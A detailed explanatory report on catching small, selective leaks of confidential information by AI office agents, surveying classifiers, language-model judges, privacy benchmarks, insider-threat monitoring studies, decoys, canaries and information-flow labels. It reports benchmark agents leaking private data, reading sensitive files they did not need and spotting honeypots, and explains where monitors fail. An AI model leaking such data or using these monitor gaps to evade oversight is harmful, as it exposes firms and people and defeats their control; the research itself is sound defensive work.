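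A person in a hurry may well copy and paste, but an AI agent normally rewords text when it answers a question or summarises a file, even if it has no intention of hiding the source. With agents, fingerprints are therefore mostly useful for catching forwarded files and quoted passages.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can recognise confidential text that nobody has registered. It learns from labelled examples, then scores each new document. According to *TIDF-DLPM* (2022), one earlier system sorted documents into private company material, public company material and everything else, and detected 97% of leaks. Shapira and colleagues object that such systems score each document as a whole, so a confidential paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless document barely changes the score. A firm could score each paragraph separately, but making so many more decisions would produce more false alarms.

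More recent classifiers start from a language model. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 78,358 examples and compared it with 48 patterns and several commercial models given only written instructions. The test set had 1,000 synthetic documents, including 100 confidential and 250 safe ones.

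| System | Confidential files recognised | False alarms on safe files |
|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | 0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen, after training | 100% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 63.2% |

The patterns also recognised none of the 100 medical files, but they found 84% of the passwords and other credentials. The trained model's result probably makes it look better than it is. GPT-4 wrote more than half of its training examples, and the commercial models, which are now old, had no training on Dobrovolskyi's categories. When two reviewers relabelled 200 files from this test and a second one, the trained model's accuracy on the files they kept was 90.8%, compared with 95.0% on the original test. The confidential category also includes documents such as military orders and files marked "TOP SECRET", which are much easier to recognise than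 a price in a friendly email.

A firm can also combine the methods, using patterns to find candidates and a model to reject the false ones. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) tried this on 3,000 strings that patterns had picked out of computer code. Half were real passwords or keys, so the patterns alone would have been wrong half the time. A trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.985 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall that has a maximum of 1. But the model only checks strings that the patterns pick out, so it can't catch a secret they miss.

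### Language models as judges

A language-model judge needs no labelled training set, since the firm can describe its secrets in ordinary English. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested this approach on prompts that developers might send to coding agents. Its policy is a 106-line text file with definitions, rules and 12 examples. The judge reads the policy and the prompt and returns "allow", "block" or "review". If the judge times out, the system blocks the prompt.

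On 927 synthetic prompts that the policy's author had not seen, the judge stopped 355 of the 368 sensitive ones (96.5%) and 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). The median check took 0.67 seconds, which would be unnoticeable in an email. Both the policy and the choice of model made a large difference. With only a one-line instruction, the same model stopped 60% of the sensitive prompts. With the full policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86% and Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64%.

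These figures are weaker evidence about the board's price than they seem. Park and colleagues' set of prompts to be blocked included passwords, attempts to manipulate the judge, and confidential business information such as unreleased product details and internal operational data. Some of the business information carried a restriction marking that made it easier to recognise, and the most useful addition to the policy was a rule about Korean words for "confidential" and "unreleased". Four of the 13 misses were business data with no such marking, which is how a secret would normally appear in one of the office agent's emails.

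The base-rate problem also remains. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the firm's million daily transfers would produce about 30,000 false alarms a day. If the firm used the judge only for the office agent, and the agent sent 50 emails a day, there would be one or two false alarms a day.

Cost matters less. Suppose the policy and an average email total 2,000 tokens. At $3 per million tokens, checking 50 emails a day costs $0.30, while checking a million transfers costs $6,000.

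*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with Google's commercial DLP tool on half a million Enron emails. The DLP tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its finds were real. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its finds were real. Processing the whole collection cost $1.50 with the DLP tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models of the time.

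Expensive models may not be necessary for such obvious secrets. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) tested models on material that researchers accidentally leave in the source files of their papers. Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model Qwen-2.5 72B both found all 50 cases of exposed credentials, Claude with no false alarms and Qwen with two. Checking 100,000 papers would cost an estimated $2,016 with Claude and $47 with Qwen. Personal data was harder to judge. Both models found all 44 cases, but with 10 or 11 false alarms each.

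A monitoring system also needs a way to handle the messages it flags. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that checks prompts to outside AI providers using patterns and its own model. Depending on the policy, the system blocks the prompt, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the real values in the reply. Substitution suits a question to an AI provider because the answer comes back. In an email, it would just give a false figure to the supplier, customer or partner who received it. The company's engineers say the system reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that no sensitive value gets out.

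### How often agents disclose private information

A separate judge would be mostly unnecessary if agents withheld private information on their own. Several benchmarks test whether they do by giving an agent an ordinary task and access to files that contain both information the task requires and information the recipient shouldn't see. Most rely on contextual integrity, the idea that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends what, about whom, to whom and on what terms. For example, an employee's salary may be sent to the payroll office but not to a customer.

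Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, found that the model recognised private information as sensitive 98% of the time when asked directly. When it had to carry out the task, it leaked some in 33% of cases, even though it had been instructed to be discreet. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and was mostly about finishing the task.

Newer agents vary widely in how often they leak information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 computer-use agents. Among those that completed more than 75% of their tasks, the leakage rate on tasks they didn't refuse ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a test of office work, *CI-Work* (2026) found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more.

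The most detailed results come from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. When the agents repeated each task five times, Opus 5 leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked, and they worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that would make sense by itself. The results therefore don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary office work.

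On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were meant to protect and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. So agents are best at protecting information that a simple pattern could also catch. They are worst at protecting facts that are private only because of the situation, such as the minimum price for Leeds.

Having the agent judge privacy in a separate step reduces leaks considerably. Wang and colleagues built PrivacyChecker, a set of instructions that makes the agent list each piece of information it is about to share, with its sender, recipient, subject, type and terms, and decide whether sharing it is appropriate. On 493 cases with GPT-4o, the leak rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3%, while the average helpfulness score fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

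In 18 of the 36 leaks that remained with another model, DeepSeek-R1, the model had listed the sensitive information but wrongly considered it acceptable to share. In 11, it had correctly decided not to share the information and then shared it anyway. A checker outside the agent that can stop the email should catch most of those 11.

In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) tested two versions of this kind of checker on 149 email tasks. In the simpler version, the checker sends a bad draft back to the agent for repair. In the other, a small model on the firm's own computers rewrites every draft to make private details more general before the checker reads it. In some tasks, the requester pressed for exact values, raw records or supporting evidence.

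| | Checker and repair | Local rewriting, then checker |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that leaked, ordinary requests | 17 of 149 | 6 of 149 |
| Emails that leaked, pressing requests | 42 of 149 | 28 of 149 |
| Outside tokens per email, ordinary requests | 58,600 | 48,300 |
| Outside tokens per email, pressing requests | 77,500 | 49,100 |

Rewriting saves tokens because the agent no longer has to repair its drafts with the whole conversation in its context. With ordinary requests, 92.6% of the emails still at least partly did their job, compared with 85.2% for the simpler version. But the better system still leaked in almost one email in five when the request was pressing. The true rate may be higher, because the program that counted the leaks used the same model as the checker and may have missed the same things.

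### What the message doesn't show

Encryption hides the content of messages, which Borders and Prakash consider a fundamental limit of DLP on the network. Sabir and colleagues cite a figure of 32% for the share of data exfiltration that uses encryption. The firm can largely avoid this problem for the office agent's email by checking the text before it is encrypted. Cai and colleagues put their checker at the point where the agent asks to send an email, and the system sends only the exact text that passed. This covers only email, and they note that calendar invitations, shared documents and web forms would need their own checks.

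Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret together. Suppose the agent tells a supplier in January that the Leeds plant won't need steel after March, and in February asks the same supplier to quote for moving heavy machinery. Each message is routine, but anyone who reads both can guess that the plant is about to close or be sold. Park and colleagues' judge checks each prompt separately, and two of the 13 it missed contained partial details that were sensitive only in combination. A judge that also read the agent's earlier messages to the same supplier would be more likely to catch the leak, but it couldn't see what the supplier had learned elsewhere.

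Very short answers cause a similar problem. If a supplier asks whether the board would accept £35 million and the agent replies "yes", a judge that sees only the reply will find nothing confidential in it. This is easy to fix when the question and the reply are in the same email thread.

A sentence is much harder to judge when its wording gives no clue about whether it is confidential. Suppose the agent writes, "Output at Leeds will fall by a third next year." This is harmless if the firm has already announced it, but a serious leak if the agent found it in the board's folder. A better model can't tell which by reading the sentence more carefully, and a model told to be cautious would have to stop every forecast the agent sends.

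Judges do better when they are given a list of the secrets. *AgentLeak* (2026) uses a judge that compares an agent's messages with a list of private details, by meaning as well as by wording. On English text, it missed 7.4% of leaks with a false-positive rate below 5%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 8.3% to 4.3% when PrivacyChecker was given a correct list of the information being shared instead of having to produce its own. A firm can't write such a list for everything in 100,000 documents, but a checker could compare each message with the files the agent read before writing it, as *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) does. The firm would need a record of what the agent read.

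## Does watching what an agent reads catch a selective leak?

An agent has to read a paragraph to judge whether it is worth stealing, and it usually has to read a lot of other material to find it. If the office agent reads 1,000 documents to write ten pages of notes on the Leeds plant, it reads about 9 MB of text and sends 30 KB. The notes blend in with its daily emails, but the 1,000 documents may well stand out in a log of the files it opened.

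Two shortcuts weaken this argument. A thief who already knows where the board keeps its papers can ask for a single file. And if the firm has a search index for its shared drive, the agent can search for "Leeds minimum price" and receive the five most relevant passages. The indexing software had already done most of the reading, so the theft leaves only a query and a short list of results. With so little to count, a monitor has to judge what the query and results mean.

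How clearly a theft shows up also depends on the agent's job. The table compares the delivery agent, which emails a form to the haulier every evening, with the office agent and an enterprise search agent that answers staff questions from the whole drive. The amounts of normal reading are assumed.

| Agent | Normal reading in a day | What looking up the board's price adds |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery agent | 30 order records, all in one folder | The first file it has ever opened outside that folder |
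| Office agent | 200 documents from many folders | One document from a folder it seldom opens |
| Search agent | Passages from anywhere on the drive, for 2,000 questions | One more question |

The files the delivery agent reads are a far better signal than the number of bytes it sends, because the agent has no reason to open the board's folder. A rule that flags every read outside the orders folder would catch the theft and cause almost no false alarms.

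The same rule is useless for the search agent, because no file is outside its job. A director and a bribed employee might type the same question, and the agent would open the same file for both. The monitor would need information about who asked and whether that person's work required the answer. The office agent falls between these two cases, as do most office workers. Researchers have been testing this kind of monitoring on people for more than 20 years.

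### ELICIT

The best-documented test evaluated a system that looks for violations of need-to-know, the rule that people may read only what their assigned task requires, even if they have access to more. *ELICIT* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) opens with the case of Leandro Aragoncillo, the FBI analyst who took documents about the Philippines. His job gave him access to them, but the country was outside his assignments.

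Sensors inside a large company's network recorded traffic for 284 days, and software turned it into more than 91 million events by over 3,900 users. About 42% of the events were file reads and 36% were listings of files or folders. The rest included searches, emails and print jobs. For privacy reasons, the sensors did not record traffic to and from the internet, so ELICIT had to find thieves without a record of what they sent there.

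Maloof and Stephens also collected context about each user, such as job description, department, projects and office floor, and built 76 detectors that combined this context with the events. One raised an alert when somebody searched for any of 13 sensitive terms, such as "proprietary". Another compared the number of documents a person opened in 15 minutes with that person's history. A third flagged people who took too many documents from colleagues outside their usual circle, as inferred from emails, departments and shared projects. A fourth flagged printing on a different floor, since about 95% of print jobs went to a printer on the user's own floor.

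A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence, then turned each user's alerts into a probability that the user was a malicious insider. Three experts on insider cases estimated how likely malicious and innocent people were to do each suspicious thing. In a network of this shape, the odds after the alerts are

O_after = O_before × Π_i [P(alert i | malicious) / P(alert i | innocent)]

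where the product covers every detector that raised an alert. For example, suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious and each alert is nine times as likely to come from a malicious user as from an innocent one. Three alerts then give a probability of 42% and four give 87%. ELICIT flagged anyone above 50%. The formula treats alerts as separate pieces of evidence, so several detectors that react to the same burst of activity can push a score too high.

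To test the system, a red team of employees playing attackers acted out five scenarios inspired by real cases, including that of Aldrich Ames. They used their own accounts on the live network and chose their own methods. Maloof and Stephens discarded two of the eight runs because a wrong setting had routed the traffic around the sensors.

| Scenario | Days active | Days detected |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gathers aviation information unrelated to the job | 4 | 4 |
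| System administrator obtains financial information (two runs) | 4 | 3 |
| Departing employee gathers many kinds of sensitive documents | 4 | 4 |
| Employee collects a large amount on an unrelated subject | 5 | 5 |
| Employee takes aviation software from an internal store | 2 | 0 |

ELICIT detected the insiders on 16 of the 19 days, or 84%, though that is a small sample. On an average day it scored 1,548 users and wrongly flagged 23 of them, a false-positive rate of 1.5%. If one thief were active every day, about one alarm in 28 would be real. Maloof and Stephens found that analysts could clear innocent users quickly because the system showed them each person's history and context.

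The sensors recorded the software theft, but the detectors were designed for documents and nobody had written one for that server, so the thief ranked 149th on the first day and 238th on the second. Monitoring what an agent reads works only for the sources it covers, and an agent may have access to databases, chat channels and code stores that each need their own rules.

Maloof and Stephens also checked whether ELICIT was just finding the busiest people. Among users above the threshold, the correlation between score and number of events was practically zero: .026 in one month and −.023 in the other. They concluded that the number of events didn't explain the detections.

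That conclusion is probably too strong for a selective leak. The correlations covered only users who already had high scores, and all the detected insiders were unusually active. The one missed day in the financial scenario had 135 events, and only two detectors responded. On the next two days, the same person produced 202 and 306 events, which set off 22 and 20 detectors respectively. A thief who opened a single file would probably produce activity more like that of the missed day.

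Staff in non-technical administrative jobs made up 10% of the users ELICIT monitored but accounted for 39% of its false alarms. On an average day, that is about nine false alarms among 155 administrators and 14 among the other 1,393 users, so ELICIT was nearly six times as likely to falsely flag an administrator as another user. Administrators handle many documents and work across departments, which is the pattern the detectors looked for. The office agent is in effect an administrator for the whole firm, so a system like this would probably flag it often.

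### How much depends on bulk reading?

ELICIT led MITRE, where Stephens worked, to study how thieves and honest employees search for information. In *An Empirical Study of Insider Threat Behavior*, Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 61 MITRE employees to a malicious or a benign role. Both roles involved money troubles and research on the same subject. Employees in the malicious role needed to bring a new employer inside information about a sensitive contract to get a better-paid job. Those in the benign role would earn a promotion for good research for an important internal team.

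Each person had ten hours over seven days on a monitored laptop. The study was double-blind. Participants thought they were testing software against keystroke logging, and the person who ran the sessions didn't know the hypotheses either.

The malicious group searched more, downloaded as much as they could find and handed over most of it, an average of 375 MB. The benign group collected less, spent time organising it and handed over 69 MB. Caputo and colleagues call these approaches "grab and go" and "synthesize and organize", and suggest that companies watch for the first.

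That advice could backfire with a selective agent. The honest employees also read a set of files, condensed them and sent the useful parts, so a detector built on this experiment might rate the agent's theft as harmless. However, an agent that didn't know where to look might still make an unusual number of searches.

Monitoring of file access has a similar gap. Gates, Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Insider Information Theft Using Features from File Access Logs*, studied a year of activity by about 2,000 users of a company's source-code store. Their 2014 paper measures how far a newly opened file f is, in the folder tree, from a file g that the user has opened before:

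score(f, g) = log(1 + steps from f up to a folder shared with g) / log(1 + steps from f up to the root)

The final score for f is the lowest score across all the user's past files. For example, the file Board/Leeds/Price is three steps from the root. It scores 0 if the office agent has opened it before, and log 2 / log 4, or 0.5, if the agent has opened another file in the Leeds folder but not this one. It scores 0.79 if the agent has opened something in the Board folder but nothing in Leeds, and 1 if the agent has never opened anything in Board.

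Gates and colleagues added thefts of different sizes to the real logs. For thefts of 1,000 to 2,500 files, their best method detected about 80% with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. It combined the number of files new to the user with how much the user's pattern had changed relative to everyone else's. Counting new files alone had a false-positive rate of almost 5% at the same detection rate. With 2,000 users, a 2.5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms in each monitoring period.

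The tests didn't include any theft of fewer than about 500 files. An ordinary user opened around 600 files in the test period, half of them for the first time, so 20 documents about Leeds would barely change the total. A score of 1 for the board's file could still be useful, but only if other new files rarely score as high.

MITRE later repeated its experiment on a larger scale. According to its *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), 150 employees took part in 2021, searching for sensitive information on a live company network, collecting it and sending it out. One group did this as part of a normal job for a government customer. A second group sent the information to a competitor, as did a third, made up of cybersecurity experts. MITRE recorded more than 10 TB of data over the week of the task and the weeks on either side. It reports that anomaly detection and data loss prevention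 were "not helpful" for finding the malicious groups.

The follow-up, MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), identified 24 ways participants removed data and 76 ways they tried to avoid suspicion. Many of these methods broke no rule. Many of the removals appeared in the logs but looked much like ordinary work, so MITRE advises companies to focus on what happens before the data leaves.

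MITRE also compared these participants with 150 employees who had done a similar task in the office in 2018, without sending anything out. Malicious employees searched and collected differently from honest ones in both settings. But most of the warning signs were visible only on the employee's own computer, not on the network.

### Linking reading to sending

An agent's reading and sending might look unusual in combination even if neither does by itself. *Analysis and Detection of Malicious Insiders* (Maybury, Chase and colleagues) describes an early test of this idea, in which a system administrator, an analyst and the administrator of a news server played insiders on part of MITRE's network. StealthWatch, a traffic monitor, found only the system administrator, because the other two did no unusual scanning or downloading.

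One method compared several kinds of evidence with a model of how insiders behave. It raised alerts on all three insiders, each within about a week of the first malicious act. But the people who built the detectors knew the analyst's planned behaviour in advance. The method also put the news administrator on a watch list 18 days before she did anything suspicious, so its success with her may have been partly luck.

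To link searching, collecting and sending, the eSentire system that Munson and colleagues built uses fewer than 25 measures, such as how many internal machines a computer contacted in the past month, how many bytes it took from them and how many it sent outside. A statistical model predicts each measure from the computer's role, its past activity and the behaviour of similar machines. The system then ranks every computer on each of the three activities, with 1 as the most suspicious, and combines the ranks:

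combined score = (r_search × r_collect × r_send)^(1/3)

A computer that ranks 1st, 10th and 1,000th scores 21.5, whereas an ordinary average would give it 337. Two suspicious ranks are thus enough to put it near the top of the list, even if the third looks normal. The system also follows large transfers of data between machines. In one example, a laptop contacts 73 machines, a server collects 3.6 GB from two others, and a personnel workstation copies 120 MB from that server and uploads it. An analyst sees all of this as one case. The system drops any case with only one kind of suspicious activity, so a backup server that just collects a lot of data doesn't keep raising alarms.

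The order of events seems to matter less than the combination. MITRE tested 5,957,005 sequences of suspicious activities on its own data and found only 13 that looked useful. With so many candidates, some of those 13 could be coincidences.

eSentire's measures mostly count machines and bytes, so they wouldn't notice an office agent that reads 20 documents and sends 40 KB. To catch a selective leak, a monitor would have to link the meaning of the two events. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to read a document meant for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and then to send a partner a combined summary. Each read is allowed and looks harmless, and only the whole session reveals the violation.

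A rule could therefore raise an alarm whenever an agent emails an outsider after opening a confidential file in the same session. But the office agent has good reasons to do this, for instance when a supplier asks about the confidential drawing of a part the supplier makes. If a fifth of the agent's 50 daily emails were legitimate emails of this kind, the rule would raise ten false alarms a day.

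### Monitoring agents instead of people

Agents are easier to log than people, who can glance at a colleague's screen without leaving a record. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for abnormal behaviour using only an agent's tool calls, which a company can record at the gateway between the agent and its tools. The record contains each call's inputs and outputs, in order, so the monitor doesn't need the model's instructions or reasoning.

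The harder part is deciding which calls are suspicious. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that some behaviour is abnormal only in relation to the task, and describes monitors that use a language model to compare what the agent does with what it was asked to do. For example, reading the board's folder is odd if a supplier has asked about delivery dates, but necessary if a director has asked for a summary of the Leeds sale.

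Canale and Soulis describe a related problem with monitors that look only at behaviour. In their test, an AI agent and an ordinary program ran the same script with the same pattern of connections, and a rule based on behaviour flagged both or neither. They argue that an agent's actions are by design what its user asked for, so the useful question is whether anyone authorised them.

Comparing an agent's behaviour with its own past also has a practical problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current software for running agents doesn't keep a baseline of behaviour across sessions, so a firm that wants one would have to build it.

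Honest agents also read more than they need. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 harmless tasks, with no malicious user or hidden instructions. Each task had a minimum set of data that was enough to complete it, but the agents could also open an irrelevant file, request every field of a record when two were enough, or load a patient's whole history when the user asked for today's readings.

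Agents read sensitive information they didn't need in anywhere from 6.8% of tasks (a small Llama model) to 52.0% (Claude Sonnet 4). GPT-5.1 did so in 20.6%. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to do this more often, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Instructing agents to respect privacy reduced the problem only slightly.

Newer models may behave differently, and Zhang and colleagues designed each task to include something the agent could wrongly read. Still, the results suggest that a strict need-to-know alarm would often go off when no one is stealing data. At GPT-5.1's rate, an office agent with 50 tasks a day would set it off about ten times a day. These lapses involve the same small amounts of data as a selective leak, unlike a burst of bulk reading.

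### Giving each task less to read

A firm can avoid some of these alarms by limiting what the agent can open. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. This is easy for the delivery agent, and denying it access to the board's folder is better than watching for visits there.

It is harder to know what an agent with a general job needs to read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that an ordinary app has a developer who can write down what it needs, whereas a language model can do almost anything and may have only a user who types a request. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes using a separate agent for each task. A filter controls which data that agent gets from the main agent's memory, and needs a person's approval to release more than usual.

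Another approach predicts which permissions a task needs from the wording of the request. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 office tasks for an imaginary company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan trained a small 355-million-parameter model on 500 of the tasks and used it to predict permissions for the other 100. Each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 based on how dangerous it was, so an agent with all 15 had a total exposure of 31.

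| What limits the agent | Exposure removed | Test tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department's limits only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Department's limits and the task model | 84.4% | 23% |

The improvement is large, but almost a quarter of the tasks would fail or require someone to grant more access. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as the task model, granted too little access in only 11% of tasks, but it also granted more unnecessary permissions. The model also relies only on the description it receives, so a prompt injection that changes the description could gain extra access.

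These permissions are also too broad to stop a selective leak. A third of the remaining unnecessary exposure came from a single permission, "database_read", which covers both harmless and highly sensitive data. To answer a supplier's question, the office agent needs to read files and send external email. Even a perfect task model would grant both permissions, and the agent could then read the board's price and send it. Noyan recommends splitting such permissions by the sensitivity of the data. For the engineering firm, that would mean letting the agent read only the supplier's own folder for the length of one task.

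Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a budget. An agent starts each task with very little access and can borrow more for a limited time. The price depends on how powerful the access is and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send messages outside. If φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent already has, they multiply the price by

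s = 1 / (1 − φ)

which is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. The third is never for sale. The system also remembers what the agent has had access to in the session. An office agent that had read a supplier's email and then opened the board's papers could not send external email until it discarded everything it had read.

That would stop the leak of the Leeds price without any judgment about the email's wording. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea, though, and it needs a sensible definition of sensitive data. If every file on the shared drive counts as sensitive, the office agent can't answer suppliers at all. If a person can approve exceptions, the protection may be weak, because users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, according to a report by the vendor that the paper cites.

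*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many leading models chose more powerful tools than they needed. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested telling agents how powerful each tool was, using eight models and 544 scenarios. This cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or about half. Such labels might reduce the false alarms that honest agents cause, but they give a thief's agent no reason to limit its access.

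Access limits also can't help when the task requires the secret. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) makes this point about employees, and it applies equally to an agent that prepares the board's papers.

### Decoys

A firm can plant decoys instead of judging every read. A decoy is a false document or credential that has no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. One decoy in Maybury's test was a web page that listed fictitious intelligence operatives. Decoys are cheap, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) says they give an unusually reliable signal because they have no legitimate use.

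If d of the N documents on a drive are decoys and a thief opens r documents at random, the chance of touching at least one decoy is

P = 1 − (1 − d/N)^r

If 100 of the 100,000 documents on a drive are decoys, 2,000 random reads have an 86% chance of including at least one. Even at 0.1% of the drive, decoys work well against somebody who copies whole folders.

An agent that can judge content doesn't read at random. It sees file names and search results first and opens what looks useful. Let a be how many times as likely it is to open a decoy as an ordinary document. The formula becomes

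P = 1 − (1 − a × d/N)^r

| Chance of opening a decoy, compared with an ordinary document | After 2,000 reads | After 20 reads |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as likely | 18% | 0.2% |
| Equally likely | 86% | 2% |
| 50 times as likely | Almost 100% | 64% |

An agent's ability to judge content can therefore help either the attacker or the defender. An agent searching for information about the Leeds sale will ignore a decoy payroll file, but it may well open a decoy board paper called "Leeds reserve price". A few decoys on the right subject can protect that subject better than a hundred scattered across many subjects.

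The same quality causes false alarms. If a director asks the office agent about Leeds, the agent may open the false board paper for a good reason. The search agent causes even more false alarms, because it opens all 100 decoys whenever it rebuilds its index. The firm could leave the decoys out of the index, but then a thief who uses the index will never find one. Decoys therefore work best in folders that honest agents have no reason to search.

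A monitor could instead ignore what the agent reads and watch for the information in the decoy. If the false board paper gives a minimum price of £38.7 million, the monitor can search outgoing email for that number. This catches only a thief who repeats the number, and an honest employee might rely on the false price by mistake.

### Testing whether decoys fool anyone

A decoy is useful only if the thief believes it is real. *WiP* (2024) describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who approved loans. The students earned a larger commission if they misused the data and referred a customer to a private lender. When 20% of the requests on the list were decoys, the decoys led to the detection of every loan that students had referred privately. However, the proportion of decoys on that list was 200 times that on the engineering firm's drive.

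Researchers have also tried to measure how attractive a decoy is. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) describes a score that compares the topics of a false file with those of the real files around it, so that someone searching for a topic finds both. The score can match related topics even if the wording differs. By then, researchers had studied the realism of complete documents much less. *Honeyquest* (2024) uses questionnaires to measure which decoys people find enticing, and *PHANTOM* (2026) generates false credentials that fit the organisation, because generic ones often don't match their surroundings.

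Most of this work concerns human readers or simple scanning programs. AI agents may be harder to fool. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one attacking agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots (entire false computer systems) when its instructions included specific clues, and 19% without them. A false document has fewer telltale signs than a false computer, so these figures may not apply to files. But they suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on a well-known, unmodified decoy product.

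Defenders can use the same ability. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a system that uses a language model to judge how realistic a honeypot is, and reports that files often gave the deception away. The engineering firm could ask a model to pick out the false documents in a folder, then rewrite the ones it finds. Some honeypots also contain text meant to make an attacking agent reveal itself or sabotage its own work. This is probably becoming less effective, because developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

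### Canaries for language models

A thief may ask a language model on an outside service to analyse a stolen document. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, try to catch the theft at that point with canaries, which are documents with an identifier hidden in the text. A filter at the AI company checks for the identifier before the model reads the document, and blocks or reports the request if it finds one.

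They tested two versions. In the first, the firm marks its real documents with characters that readers can't see or can't tell apart from normal ones. In the second, a language model writes a false document whose word choice encodes the identifier, and invisible characters hold a second copy of it.

| Treatment of the text | Marked real documents | False documents with both kinds of mark |
|---|---|---|
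| Ordinary handling, such as copying and pasting | 100% recovered | 100% recovered |
| Routine clean-up | 100% recovered | 100% recovered |
| Deliberate attempts to remove the mark | Not reliable | 97% recovered |

The filter caused no false positives, because it checks each identifier with a cryptographic key and doesn't have to judge the content. Raz and colleagues also tested it against simulated ransomware that used a language model to examine stolen files, and the filter blocked the ransomware before it encrypted anything. But combining the marks badly can cut the 97% to zero, because one kind of mark interferes with another.

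This method is useful against selective leaks because the filter checks the original text for the mark before the model can summarise it. A summary would no longer contain the mark. However, the AI company has to run the filter, and the method does nothing if the thief runs an open model on a private computer.

The engineering firm could run its own filter on the traffic between the office agent and the company that hosts its model. The filter could block only the false documents, because the agent has to read real ones to do its job. It would then stop any request that led the agent to read a false paper about Leeds, whether a thief or a director made the request.

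## Can tracking where information came from stop a leak of any size?

The office agent needs confidential files for some of its work, so the firm could let it read them but restrict where it may send anything it writes afterwards. Information-flow control does this by labelling data, carrying the labels over to everything derived from it, and blocking labelled data from being sent to forbidden destinations. Because it relies on the labels rather than the message's size or content, it can stop a one-word leak as easily as a copy of the whole archive. It also stops many harmless messages, and much of the recent research tries to block fewer of them.

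### Labels and the check at the exit

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the standard model in 1976. Each piece of data has a label, ordered from less to more restrictive. As *SPA* (2026) summarises it, information may flow from a source to a destination only if the order of their labels permits it. The simplest version has two labels, public and secret. Public data may go anywhere, but secret data may go only to destinations cleared for secrets.

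The model also needs a rule for text that draws on several sources. If z derives from x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔, the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Joining public and secret gives secret. Denning called this a lattice model because a lattice, in mathematics, is an ordered set in which any two members have a join.

Most companies need more than two labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let a label be the list of people who may read the data. The join is then the overlap between the lists. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file, and Bob, Carl and Dee may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a text that draws on both. At the exit, the system lets a message go only if

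recipients ⊆ readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

which means that every recipient must be on both lists. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, uses the same rule.

Suppose a supplier asks the office agent whether the Leeds plant will need weekend deliveries in the spring. The agent opens the payroll file, finds that weekend overtime ends in March, and writes, "Leeds won't need weekend deliveries after March."

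| Step | Who may read what the agent now has |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the supplier's email | All staff and the supplier |
| It opens the payroll file | The payroll team |
| It writes the sentence | The payroll team |
| It tries to email the sentence to the supplier | Still the payroll team, so the system blocks the email |

The sentence is 48 characters long. It contains no name or salary and probably shares no phrase with the payroll file, so checks based only on the outgoing text would have little evidence of a leak. The label check doesn't depend on the text's length or content, so it would also have blocked a 40 KB summary or the single word "no". No one at the firm has to guess what the information is worth to the supplier.

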